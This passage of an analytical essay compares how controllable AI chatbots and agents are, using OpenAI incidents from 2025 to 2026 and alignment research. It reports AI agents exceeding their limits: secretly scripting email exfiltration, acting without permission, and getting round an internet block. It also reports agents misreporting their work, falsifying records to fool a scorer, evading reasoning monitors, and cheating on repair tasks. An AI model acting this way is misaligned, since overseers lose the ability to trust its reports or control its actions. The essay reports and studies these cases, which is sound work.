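In September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents under a new reporting framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of those four as critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). California's lawsuit against the company alleges 80 incidents in all. These counts can't show whether misconduct became more common, because OpenAI was also looking harder for incidents and publishing more of them.

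In the autumn, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that significant losses of control are already happening.

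OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model sometimes acted without asking permission and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there is always "a trade-off" and the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to choose between persistence and staying within limits. The bakery's developer faces the same choice when setting a reward for admitting failure.

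Holding the model back is evidence that OpenAI had learned something since HH, which it launched despite its testers' doubts. The next release was only a partial improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of their reports. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading the programs that monitor its reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

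### Evidence that developers can repair such faults

The most hopeful results come from an experiment in which AI agents repaired other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in those models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents read the research literature, proposed and tested training methods, and shared the results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate program scored their work.

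The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one a method had closed. If a model starts at 0.6 on a test with a maximum of 1 and rises to 0.7, the method has closed 0.1/0.4, or 25 per cent, of the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven and zero if a method makes no progress on one of the tests. A method that closes 64 per cent of the gap on one test and 4 per cent on another has an ordinary average of 34 per cent but a geometric mean of √(0.64 × 0.04), or 16 per cent.

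For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The repairs worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and for almost every fault they held up when another program questioned the model over several turns. This is surprising under a theory of loosely tied drives, because the correction carried over to situations outside the training. But it carried over only when the agents had worked on several tests at once, rather than on a single test.

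In seven of the ten cases, the researchers could compare the agents' methods with ideas from 28 experienced people, and the agents' best method did better every time. But the people had no chance to refine their ideas, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, so the comparison is weak evidence that the agents are better researchers.

The agents reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two sycophancy runs that served as comparisons for other experiments, they closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. In the main experiments they worked on small models with about 2 to 7 billion weights, and each method got around half an hour of training. A harder trial used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 raised this early version's score in a safety audit to 65 per cent with only about 2,400 training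 examples, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training during which the July agents' cheating had grown.

The repairing agents sometimes cheated too, and the researchers caught them in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the 39 methods became a reported result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a less visible danger, that research by AI could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. That danger is smallest for faults with good tests, like the ten in this experiment.

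OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, also used special training on two large commercial models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The training cut their rate of covert rule-breaking from around 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Part of the fall came from the models recognising that they were being tested. Apollo Research warned that developers could mistake such a model for an aligned one, though it did not think the models of the time were capable of the most worrying kinds of scheming.

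Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in real programming work. All six respected them more often in real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points. When models correctly identified the test's purpose, they respected the warning 61 per cent of the time. When they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, they did so only 23 per cent of the time, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. The test and real cases were only roughly matched, but the result is encouraging for everyday use.

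Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as low in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. The company is judging its own product, and a model with a low risk of serious harm can still fail often in small ways.

### Chatbots and agents compared

OpenAI's record offers a dated example of each part of controllability for both kinds of system:

| | Chatbots | Agents |
|---|---|---|
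| Predict | Cotra described sycophantic models in September 2021, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025. | In a study of 3 November 2026, a test understated how often six models respect warnings in real work. |
| Detect | Users noticed HH's flattery within two days of its release in April 2025. | A team saw warning signs in late May 2026, but OpenAI uncovered the July attack only after an alert on 19 July. |
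| Correct | GPT-5 scored 0.052 for sycophancy in August 2025, against 0.145 for GPT-4o. | GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests in November 2026, but omitted known obstacles more often. |
| Stop | OpenAI began withdrawing HH on 28 April 2025 and finished in about 24 hours. | On 20 September 2026, a monitor flagged an agent that had got round an internet block after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. |

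In both of the best-known cases, outsiders noticed the problem before OpenAI acted. Users complained about HH, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. An agent in an internal test has no users to complain about it, so if the July agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own systems, the company would have had to notice the problem without outside help.

Developers' predictions of misbehaviour are weak for both chatbots and more capable agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated use of the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes the limitations of each of the company's methods. One is that more capable models more easily notice inconsistencies in a simulation, so a simulation that seemed real to one generation may seem artificial to the next.

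### Where the comparison breaks down

Chatbots did not act to resist correction. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, its users campaigned for its return, but the model did nothing. The July agents came somewhat closer, since they tried to falsify the records that people would use to catch them, but they did this to fool a scorer. The agents that set up a new message board after OpenAI's repairs were probably solving the same problem again, without any information that people had wanted the old board removed.

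OpenAI could give thumbs-up ratings less weight and still have a useful chatbot, but it can't stop rewarding agents for finishing their work, because that is what customers pay for. It can also grade how they finish, and since July it has been expanding graders that reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken. These graders are proxies too, but developers can usually check them against the facts, whereas nobody can check in the same way whether a conversation left a lonely person better off.

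Agents also leave people less time to catch a mistake. A chatbot's bad advice normally does harm through a person, who may ignore it or ask a friend first, although Eugene Torres and others did neither. An agent can act on its own mistake at once. The attack on Hugging Face was over by 13 July, before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" and feared that it might be the last one.

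Faster monitoring would help if someone acts on the alerts. In August, OpenAI told staff to pause an agent's activity after the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The run in September continued for about two and a half hours after its alert.
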